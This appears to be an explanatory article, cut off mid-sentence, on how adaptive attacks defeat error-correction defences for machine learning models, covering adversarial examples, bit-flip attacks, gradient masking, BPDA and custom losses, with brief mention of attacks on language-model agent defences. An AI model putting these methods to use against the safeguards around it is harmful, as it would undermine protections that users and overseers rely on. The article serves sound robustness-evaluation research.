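# Adaptive attacks on defences that use error correction

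## How error correction is used to defend a model

An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to data so that whoever reads it later can detect damage and often undo it. Memory chips, discs and radio links rely on such codes. Machine learning researchers use the same idea to protect models against tampering. They add redundancy to some part of the system, check that part for signs of interference, and decode back to the right answer when they find any. How well this works depends a good deal on the source of the errors, because chip faults occur without regard to the code, while an attacker who knows the code can choose where to introduce errors.

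In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, Hamming (1950) was concerned only with accidental faults. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two relay computers with a total of 8,900 relays, and two or three relays failed every day. The machines could detect a failure, but detection often stopped the computation, and nobody was there to restart it at night or over a weekend. Hamming wanted a way of writing numbers that would let the machine find and correct the wrong digit.

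### Codewords, distance and decoding

A code is a set of strings of equal length, called codewords. Data is stored and sent only as codewords, so any other string is a sign of error. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10110 and 11111 are at distance 2. The minimum distance of a code, written d, is the smallest distance between any two different codewords.

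Errors must change at least d positions to turn one codeword into another, so checking whether a string is a codeword detects any pattern of up to d − 1 errors. Correcting errors requires a decoder, the simplest of which replaces the damaged string with the nearest codeword. If t errors occur, the damaged string is at distance t from the original. Any other codeword within distance t of the damaged string would be at most 2t from the original, which is impossible when 2t is smaller than d. Nearest-codeword decoding therefore corrects up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down.

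The five-bit repetition code has two codewords, 00000 for the bit 0 and 11111 for the bit 1, so its minimum distance d is 5. Nearest-codeword decoding is a majority vote. Hamming pointed out that, for a fixed distance, correcting more errors means detecting fewer. A code with d = 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect four. The table shows what happens to the stored string 11111 in each of these three settings.

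| Errors | String after the errors | Correct two (majority vote) | Correct one, otherwise reject | Detect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11110 | 1 (right) | 1 (right) | reject |
| 2 | 10110 | 1 (right) | reject | reject |
| 3 | 10010 | 0 (wrong) | reject | reject |
| 4 | 10000 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | reject |
| 5 | 00000 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

With three errors, the majority vote returns the wrong bit and gives no warning. Rejecting more often instead of repairing reduces these silent mistakes but causes more interruptions.

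### Attacks on a classifier

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on models comes from image classification. A classifier is a network that computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest logit. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, under a stated measure of size. For images, the usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

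In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the budget as one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They argue that without such a statement, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They recommend white-box testing, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the opponent has studied the whole system and rely only on a small secret, such as a key, which they can replace if it leaks.

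White-box access makes gradient attacks possible. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's output is for the true label y. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to the input, that is, the direction in which a small change of the pixels raises the loss fastest, and moves the image that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test, repeats one step many times:

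xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and α sets the step size. The sign function keeps only a plus or a minus for each pixel, and Proj brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack.

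Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 46% in 2017, and later work has raised that figure considerably. Ideally, robust accuracy would be measured against the worst change that the budget allows, but Carlini and colleagues explain that this worst case normally can't be computed exactly. A published figure therefore covers only the attacks that somebody ran, and the true value can only be equal or lower. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its stated goal. It is the usual measure when there is no single right label, such as when an attacker tries to make a language model send an email that its user never asked for.

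### Check, decode, answer or reject

In a detect-and-correct defence, the defender first adds redundancy. When the model runs, a detector checks whether the redundant parts still agree. If they disagree, a corrector looks for the nearest valid version, and the system either answers from that version or rejects the case.

In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply error correction to the weights of a neural network. In their test on handwritten digits, they adjusted the first layer of a trained network so that the weights in each column of its matrix add up to zero. The layer's outputs, before the bias and the activation function, then also add up to zero for any input, so the detector only has to add them up. If the sum is not zero, the corrector finds the smallest total change to the weights that would satisfy this constraint and several hundred others, subtracts that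 change, and recomputes the output.

Researchers have put versions of this pipeline in four places.

| Place | Source of redundancy | Check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | A long codeword for each class | Compare the predicted bits with all codewords; answer with the closest class, or reject |
| Inputs | The regularity of natural images and sound | Flag unusual inputs, or rebuild the input before the model processes it |
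| Stored weights | Check bits, or arithmetic rules that the weights obey | Test the weights on loading or in use; restore the changed ones |
| Text | The regularity of language, or the user's known request | Flag, remove or rewrite suspicious passages; block an action |

The best-known design for class labels comes from Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. For inputs, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) covers automatic speech recognition (ASR) with a neural codec in front of it. The codec is a network that compresses and rebuilds the recording, which may remove the attacker's perturbation. For weights, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, hide check bits in the least significant bits of the model, and Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized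 Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, combine a code with a secret rearrangement of the network's channels. Defences for text include *AttriGuard* (2026), which protects language-model agents, models that can operate tools such as email, by testing whether outside text rather than the user's request caused an agent's action.

The theorem about d does not apply equally in all four cases. It applies directly to stored weights, where flipped bits are errors and a block with few enough of them decodes correctly. With class labels, d counts the output bits that must change, but the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, and a tiny change to the pixels may flip many output bits at once. Verma and Swami argue that spacing codewords further apart forces the attacker to make a larger change to the input. This assumes that the network's logits are about as sensitive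 to the input as those of an ordinary network, which they observed on several datasets but did not prove. Most defences on inputs and text have no list of codewords and hence no d, so for them coding theory suggests a design but provides no guarantee.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Many reliability calculations start from the assumption that each bit flips independently with some probability p. A block of n bits whose code corrects t errors then fails with probability

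P(fail) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t + 1 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. Rahaman and colleagues use this formula for their codes on weights. For the five-bit repetition code with p = 1%, it gives about one failure in 100,000. Suppose that someone stores a million bits in this way, five copies each. Random errors at that rate will hit some 50,000 of the five million copies and ruin only about ten of the original bits. An attacker needs three flips to ruin any bit they like, and with 50,000 flips could ruin more than 16,000.

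*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and targeted bit flips on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with no error-correcting code protecting it. The network's weights were stored in 93 million bits, and it classified 69.8% of the test images correctly. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 bits, chosen by using gradients to find the most damaging ones, lowered it to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among a thousand classes.

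The same thing happens with inputs. Verma and Swami concede in a footnote that adversarial perturbations, unlike the noise in coding theory, are not random, but they still consider the analogy useful. In their tests, random noise did much less damage than an adversarial attack to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without their defence. The classifier scored 86.4% on clean images, 81.5% after they added random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 7.0% under PGD.

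A random test can also miss a weakness altogether. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but an attacker would search for it. The column sums of Lu and colleagues have such a weakness. The researchers tested the method with 70 to 420 errors at random positions among some 200,000 weights, and the chance that random errors leave the outputs adding up to zero is nil. But an attacker can add an amount to one weight and subtract the same amount from another in the same column. The column still adds up to zero, so the detector finds nothing and the corrector never starts. This is not a flaw for the method's stated purpose, which is to keep machines such as Mars rovers running in harsh conditions, but it means that the test results cannot support a claim of security.

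Against an attacker, the average number of errors per codeword matters much less than the number in the worst codeword. Rahaman and colleagues point out that random faults keep the expected number in each codeword small, whereas a targeted attack maximises the number in one of them. They therefore use a secret key to decide which weights share a codeword. An attacker without the key can still choose which weights to hit but cannot tell which of them belong together, so the bit flips scatter over many codewords, much as random ones would. Relying on a secret key is acceptable by the standards of cryptography, but the protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret.

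### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

A non-adaptive attack is a fixed or standard attack that the tester runs without changing it for the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in the same sense, for attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense".

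A repetition code shows the difference between a non-adaptive and an adaptive attack. Suppose that a defender stores five copies of every sensitive bit of a model and takes a majority vote when reading it. A non-adaptive attacker lists the most damaging bits in the unprotected model and flips one stored copy of each. Every vote is four to one for the correct value, so the model runs unchanged. An adaptive attacker flips three copies of each bit on the same list, and the decoder passes the wrong values to the model as correct. Someone who tested only the first attack could have reported complete protection, although an attacker who knows about the code needs only three flips per bit instead of one.

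Carlini and colleagues call a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and some recent evaluations test against both non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* reports attack success rates under a fixed set of attacks and under an attacker who adapts to the defence and has 200 attempts at each test case. Success rates under the two kinds of attack can differ greatly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences for language models and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

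## Why a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is

The near-zero success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned were mostly accurate for the attacks the developers had run. They misled readers because a claim of robustness covers every change the budget allows, including those the developers' attacks missed.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Suppose that a test set holds n images x₁, …, xₙ with the right labels y₁, …, yₙ, and that f is the classifier. Its true robust accuracy at budget ε is

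RA(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all perturbations δ of size ε or less.

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so an image counts as robust only if the classifier classifies it correctly for every allowed δ.

An attack A picks just one perturbation, A(xᵢ), for each image, so a tester who runs it measures

RA_A(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

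The minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member, so RA(ε) ≤ RA_A(ε) for every attack A that respects the budget. This holds even for an attack that leaves every image unchanged, in which case RA_A(ε) is the classifier's ordinary accuracy. A better attack brings RA_A(ε) closer to RA(ε), but no attack within the budget can push it below RA(ε).

Testing with a weak attack overestimates a defence's accuracy under attack, because the search for δ misses some perturbations that would fool the model. Testing more images doesn't correct this bias, though it does reduce the random error in an estimate of ordinary accuracy, which may be too high or too low. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

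A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, since anyone can run it on the altered image and see the mistake. A failed attack means either that no bad perturbation exists within the budget or that the search missed one. How much we learn from a failure depends on whether the attack would have found a bad perturbation if one existed, and Uesato and colleagues recommend asking this before looking at any results.

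Running several attacks helps only if the tester combines their results image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true robust accuracy is zero because no image survives both. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack they have tried.

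### What a proof adds

Attacks can only lower the upper bound. Finding out how low the true value might be takes a proof. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that also have a certificate for the whole budget. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so

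certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

Randomised smoothing yields certificates for a classifier of any design. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and answers with the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Suppose that under the noise the classifier returns the winning class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) below

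R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64.

To prove this for two classes, Cohen and colleagues looked for the least robust classifier that still returns the winning class with probability p_A. That classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of size ‖δ‖ towards the boundary lowers the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The vote over noisy copies resembles the majority vote of a repetition code, but the attacker's change affects every copy, and the proof accounts for this.

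On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of their classifiers got 67% of unaltered images right and had a certificate at radius 0.5 for 49% of them. It was therefore known, before anyone attacked the classifier, that its true robust accuracy at that radius was between 49% and 67%. The researchers estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image and left a chance of up to 0.1% that a given certificate was wrong.

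Certificates have since become faster to compute. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) introduces a method that makes the certification step nearly ten times faster. Another approach needs no sampling and uses a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, whose output scores can change by at most L times the size of the change in the input. The lead of the top score over the runner-up, divided by L√2, is then a certified ℓ2 radius, which the defender can compute from a single run of the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones.

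The guarantee covers only the stated measure of size, and the certified radii are still small. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 colour values. Changing all of them by 8 of 255 steps, the usual ℓ∞ budget, is a change of about 12 in the ℓ2 norm, but Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images at radius 3. This conversion matters because the best smoothing certificates for ℓ∞ budgets come from translating ℓ2 radii, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Brau and colleagues add that a certificate proves an answer is stable, not that it is correct. They also note that nobody has yet certified a transformer, the type of network behind language models, at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

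### Codes with a proof against an informed attacker

Coding theory also has a proof that holds against an adaptive attacker. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the secret key. It is mainly used for watermarking, in which a developer hides a codeword in the random choices a model makes while generating an image or text, so that the key holder can later recognise the output. To remove the watermark, an attacker has to damage the codeword until it no longer decodes.

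Early robustness proofs for pseudorandom codes covered only oblivious errors, which don't depend on any codewords the attacker has seen. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes a contrived model that shows how weak this guarantee can be. The model watermarks its answers unless the prompt carries the watermark. It is as robust to oblivious errors as the original watermark, but an attacker can get unmarked text in two queries, without any editing, by pasting the first answer in as the second prompt.

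Adaptive robustness does not depend on the strength of any particular attack. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) defines it as a game. A challenger draws a secret key, and the attacker collects as many codewords as they like, then submits a string. The attacker wins if the string is close enough to a codeword they received but fails to decode. The code is adaptively robust if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

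Alrabiah and colleagues proved that a known family of pseudorandom codes has this property even if the attacker holds the public key, which lets anybody produce codewords. The code tolerates any error rate below one half for detection alone, and any rate below one quarter if the codeword also carries a one-bit message. Neither limit can be improved, because randomly changing half of the bits erases the codeword, and an attacker can always build a string that differs from codewords for two different messages in only a quarter of its positions.

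The proof covers only substituted bits and holds for suitable choices of the code's parameters, so it doesn't cover every code that a developer might deploy. Inserting a word into a text shifts everything after it. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives the first binary public-key code that withstands insertions and deletions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for robustness even when the attacker knows the whole watermarking key. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) points out that any attack that works under the basic definition also breaks adaptive robustness, since an adaptive attacker can do everything a weaker one can.

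The guarantee is also stated in terms of errors in the codeword. The number of errors that a given change to the picture causes depends on the model that converts the picture back into bits, and the proof does not cover that step.

### Independent errors and errors with one cause

Many defences have neither a certificate nor a proof of this kind, and a probability calculation is no substitute for one. For example, a classifier might give each class a 16-bit codeword, with a minimum distance d of 8. Its decoder rounds each of the 16 outputs to a bit and picks the nearest codeword, so it corrects any 3 errors. If each bit is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the binomial formula gives 4 or more errors in about 0.7% of cases and 5 or more in about 0.09%. These low rates depend on the assumption of independence.

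Suppose an attacker picks the codeword nearest to the correct one and flips 5 of the 8 bits in which the two differ. The string is then 5 bits from the correct codeword and 3 from the wrong one, so the decoder returns the wrong class every time. If the attacker flips only 4, the string is equally far from both codewords, and the outcome depends on how the decoder breaks ties. Those 4 bits are a quarter of the codeword, which is also the limit for pseudorandom codes that carry a message.

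Five random errors do much less harm. They leave the string closer to a given wrong codeword at distance 8 than to the right one only if all five fall among the 8 positions where the two codewords differ. This happens in 56 of the 4,368 possible choices, or 1.3%. Even if the code has 16 codewords, each at distance 8 from all the others, five random errors produce a wrong class outright in only about 19% of cases.

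The independence assumption fails because all 16 bits come from the same image. An attacker who changes the image changes all the outputs together, and can push several of them in a useful direction at once. The 5% error rate can be the same whether or not this happens. At that rate, an image has 0.8 wrong bits on average. If the errors are independent, about one image in 1,200 has 5 or more of them. An attacker could instead cause exactly 5 errors in 16% of the images and none in the rest, varying the positions so that each bit is still wrong 5% of the time. If each set of errors pointed towards one wrong codeword, the classifier would fail on 16% of images. With independent errors it would fail on at most 0.7%, the share of images with 4 or more errors.

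The 5% error rate is usually too low as well, because researchers tend to measure it on clean images or under random noise, whereas an attacker raises both the error rate and the correlation between errors. A defender needs to know the largest number of bits that one perturbation within the budget can flip towards a single wrong codeword, which again requires a worst-case search.

### How the measured number gets too high

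An attack can fail because it maximises the wrong loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations used losses that were not. Suppose an attacker of the 16-bit classifier adds up the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), over the 16 bits, where m is positive for a right bit and negative for a wrong one. Three bits that are badly wrong, with m = −10, add about 30 to the sum, but the decoder corrects all three. Five bits that are only just wrong, with m = −0.1, add about 3.7 and change the class. Maximising the sum therefore favours the harmless result, even with a perfect optimiser.

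Even with a suitable loss, the search needs gradients that lead it towards a successful perturbation. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attack but leaves in place the perturbations that fool the model. This is easy to do, sometimes by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences' developers had set.

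They found three causes of masked gradients. Some defences contain steps with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others make random choices on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The rest chain so many network evaluations together that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The output codes of Verma and Swami also masked gradients, because their decoder was numerically unstable.

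Thermometer encoding, one of the nine, illustrates the rounding problem. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes nothing in the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers designed a special attack for these discrete inputs, trained the network against it, and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8 of 255 steps. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, because the network had learned to resist a weak attack. They measured roughly 50% for the same kind of training without the encoding, so the defence had made the network less robust.

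Other tests stop the attack too early. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they knew of cases that needed a million. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random runs at each one, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

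The number of random starts matters for the same reason. If an attack has a 20% chance of success from each random start, a tester who starts once will report 80% robust accuracy. With ten independent starts, the figure for the same classifier is about 11%. An attacker can usually do the extra computation, so a defence that merely makes each attack ten times slower has not become more robust.

Some testers compute adversarial images for another model, often the one without the defence, and check whether the images also fool the defended model. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoising network that cleans an image before classification and had won a competition in which the attackers didn't know the defences. At ε = 2/255 on ImageNet, it kept 75% accuracy against images that fooled the undefended classifier. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to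 0%. Running the transferred attack for longer would not have closed the gap, because it optimised images for a different model.

A fixed attack set is an extreme case of a weak attack because it involves no search. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers commonly test language-model defences on collections of malicious prompts that had worked against earlier models. A developer can tune a defence until it blocks all of them without learning whether it will block new ones. On one set of test scenarios, the fixed attack never succeeded, while human participants in a contest succeeded on every scenario. The same problem arises when developers train an image classifier on one attack and then test it with that attack.

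### Warning signs in published results

Readers can often spot a weak evaluation without running any attack themselves. Some attacks must be at least as strong as others because they give the attacker more freedom or more information. If an attack with such an advantage does worse than the one without it, it was badly run. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list several such signs of a weak evaluation.

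| Sign | Why it should not happen | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above zero at huge budgets | With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class | The attack is faulty or can't follow the gradients |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too | Gradient masking |
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it | The iterative attack gets stuck, or its step size is wrong |
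| Random sampling finds bad perturbations that a gradient attack misses | Gradients should guide the search better than chance | Gradient masking or a faulty attack |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every perturbation within the small budget is also within the large one | A faulty attack |
| No curve of accuracy against budget | Such a curve is cheap to make for most attacks | Readers can't check the first or fifth sign |

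Plotting accuracy against attack budget can expose a weak attack because the best possible accuracy is known at large budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a developer reports 60% accuracy on ten classes at that budget, the attack must have failed. A single figure at a small budget, such as 60% at ε = 8/255, can't be checked this way.

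The published results for thermometer encoding already showed that the white-box attack used to test it was too weak. That attack was supposed to be the stronger test but left accuracy at 80%, while images that fooled a different network reduced it to 67%. The true accuracy under attack can't be higher than the lowest measured figure, so 80% was already an overestimate when it was published. These results didn't show how much further accuracy could fall, and the later attack reduced it to 30%.

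Uesato and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, using PGD and an attack that needs no gradients. The second attack estimates the best direction from the model's outputs at random nearby points. On a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. These results make masked gradients unlikely and are much better evidence of robustness than a single failed attack, although 47% is still only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

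A defence that shows no warning signs may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some useless defences would pass every item. For example, randomised defences also hamper gradient-free attacks, so gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can fail together and leave the results in the expected order. Trying an adaptive attack is not enough either. Almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 had been tested with one, but the developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own.

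## How an attack is adapted to a defence

To adapt an attack to a new defence, a tester first has to work out which part of the defence is stopping the existing attack. Papers that broke defences rarely explained how to do this, because they usually presented only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote down what they suspected at the start, what they tried and what failed for each of the thirteen defences they attacked.

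"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" describes attacks on defences that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and that illustrated different ideas. The researchers read each defence's paper and looked for reasons why it might still be vulnerable. They then studied the code, and often learned more from it than from the theory. Their hypotheses were usually simple, for example that the defence's developers had stopped their attack too early. They then wrote a loss function that represented the attacker's goal, chose a method to optimise it, ran the attack, and used whatever went wrong to revise the loss.

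They circumvented all thirteen, and the developers of twelve confirmed the new results. The share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. However, the notes on the individual cases record no analysis of adaptive attacks for three of the thirteen.

### The recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues start with plain gradient descent on the simplest loss that might work and add a component only when the simple attack fails, which makes failures easier to diagnose. They also attack the whole defence at once wherever they can. One defence compressed each image before classifying it, keeping only the largest coefficients of its frequency transform. Its developers had made adversarial images for the classifier alone and shown that compression neutralised them. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack on the compressor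 and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per handwritten digit, about the same as the 15 for an undefended network.

If a defence has many parts, it often helps an attacker to find the one that most affects its output. One classifier based on generative models added up four terms for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term differed much between classes. They attacked that term and reduced accuracy to below 5% on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

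Another theme is to check that the loss is consistent, meaning that improving it brings the attack closer to success. One defence used an ordinary classifier plus ten detectors, one per class, and accepted a prediction only if the detector for the predicted class scored high enough. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But if the classifier predicts "cat", a high score from the "truck" detector does not help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class t, pushed the classifier just far enough to predict t, and then raised only the score of detector t. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

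The choice of optimiser also matters. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the network's output jumps after tiny changes to the image, and the gradient at a point is valid only in a tiny region around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random points near the image to estimate the general slope, and took 100 steps along it. The developers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for the version with adversarial training, which the new attack reduced to 0.16%.

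Sometimes the standard optimiser works but its settings are wrong. An ensemble trained to be diverse had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from ten to 250 cut it to 10%. Three repetitions of the attack reduced it to 7%, and a different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%.

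Testers can't apply these themes as fixed rules. One defence took a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using a loss on the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because an attacker needs only two of the three votes. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't look for a better loss.

### Gradients through steps that have none

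The smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding also works on many correctors. In this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence forwards and uses the approximation only to compute the gradient. For a corrector C, a classifier f and a smooth function g with g(x) ≈ C(x), the approximate gradient is

∇ₓL(f(C(x)), y) ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = C(x).

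J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. If the corrector returns an image close to the one it received, the attacker can use g(x) = x. J_g is then the identity matrix and disappears from the formula, so the attacker computes the gradient at the repaired image and applies it to the original.

Suppose a corrector rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and one pixel has the value 0.62. The classifier receives 0.6, and the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker learns that the classifier's loss would rise if the rounded pixel were brighter, and keeps raising the original. At ε = 8/255, the pixel can reach 0.651, which rounds to 0.7, so a change of 0.031 to the input changes the value the classifier receives by 0.1.

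BPDA works only as well as g approximates the real step. Tramèr and colleagues warn that it is not a general method for handling non-differentiable functions, and say that the loss must already be almost differentiable.

If a corrector makes random choices r on every run, the attacker averages the gradient over them, as Athalye and colleagues did with stochastic activation pruning. This is expectation over transformation (EOT):

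∇ₓ E_r[L(f(C_r(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(C_rⱼ(x)), y), summed over n independent draws r₁, …, rₙ.

Attacking ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, required both techniques. ME-Net randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which has no convenient derivative. PGD with BPDA alone left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about what its developers had reported. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step, accuracy fell to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. Ordinary adversarial training gives the same network more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the developers, like those of thermometer encoding, had trained against too weak an attack.

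An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness while the attack is running. Mixup Inference blends each input with random other images. Its original evaluation averaged the finished perturbations from several PGD runs, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending, with fresh random images at each step, and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

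### Losses that measure success

Attackers usually begin with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of the right class is −(1 − p_y). If p_y is 0.99999, the derivative is −0.00001, and if p_y is even closer to 1, a computer may round the derivative to zero. The attack can then stall even though a successful perturbation is close by.

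A margin loss avoids this by working on the logits directly:

m(x) = max z_i(x) − z_y(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than y.

Here z_i is the logit of class i. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its derivatives with respect to the two logits involved are always +1 and −1, however confident the network is.

Some defences are best attacked with a custom loss function. One of the thirteen defences assigns a fixed target vector to each class and predicts the class whose vector is closest to the network's output, like an output code with real numbers instead of bits. Its developers had attacked it by converting the distances into logits and using a cross-entropy loss. The top logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, which is about the worst case for that loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance to each wrong class's target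 vector directly. Accuracy fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

That is also an example of a multi-targeted attack. The attacker runs one attack for each wrong class t and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. With ten classes, this takes nine runs. It often works better than a single attack towards any class other than the true class y, which may move towards the class that looks closest at first and get stuck. It can also be easier to write a consistent loss for one target class, as with the ten detectors.

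Feature matching doesn't aim at a class score at all. The attacker picks a clean image x* from another class and looks for a perturbed image x′ within the budget that minimises

‖h(x′) − h(x*)‖²,

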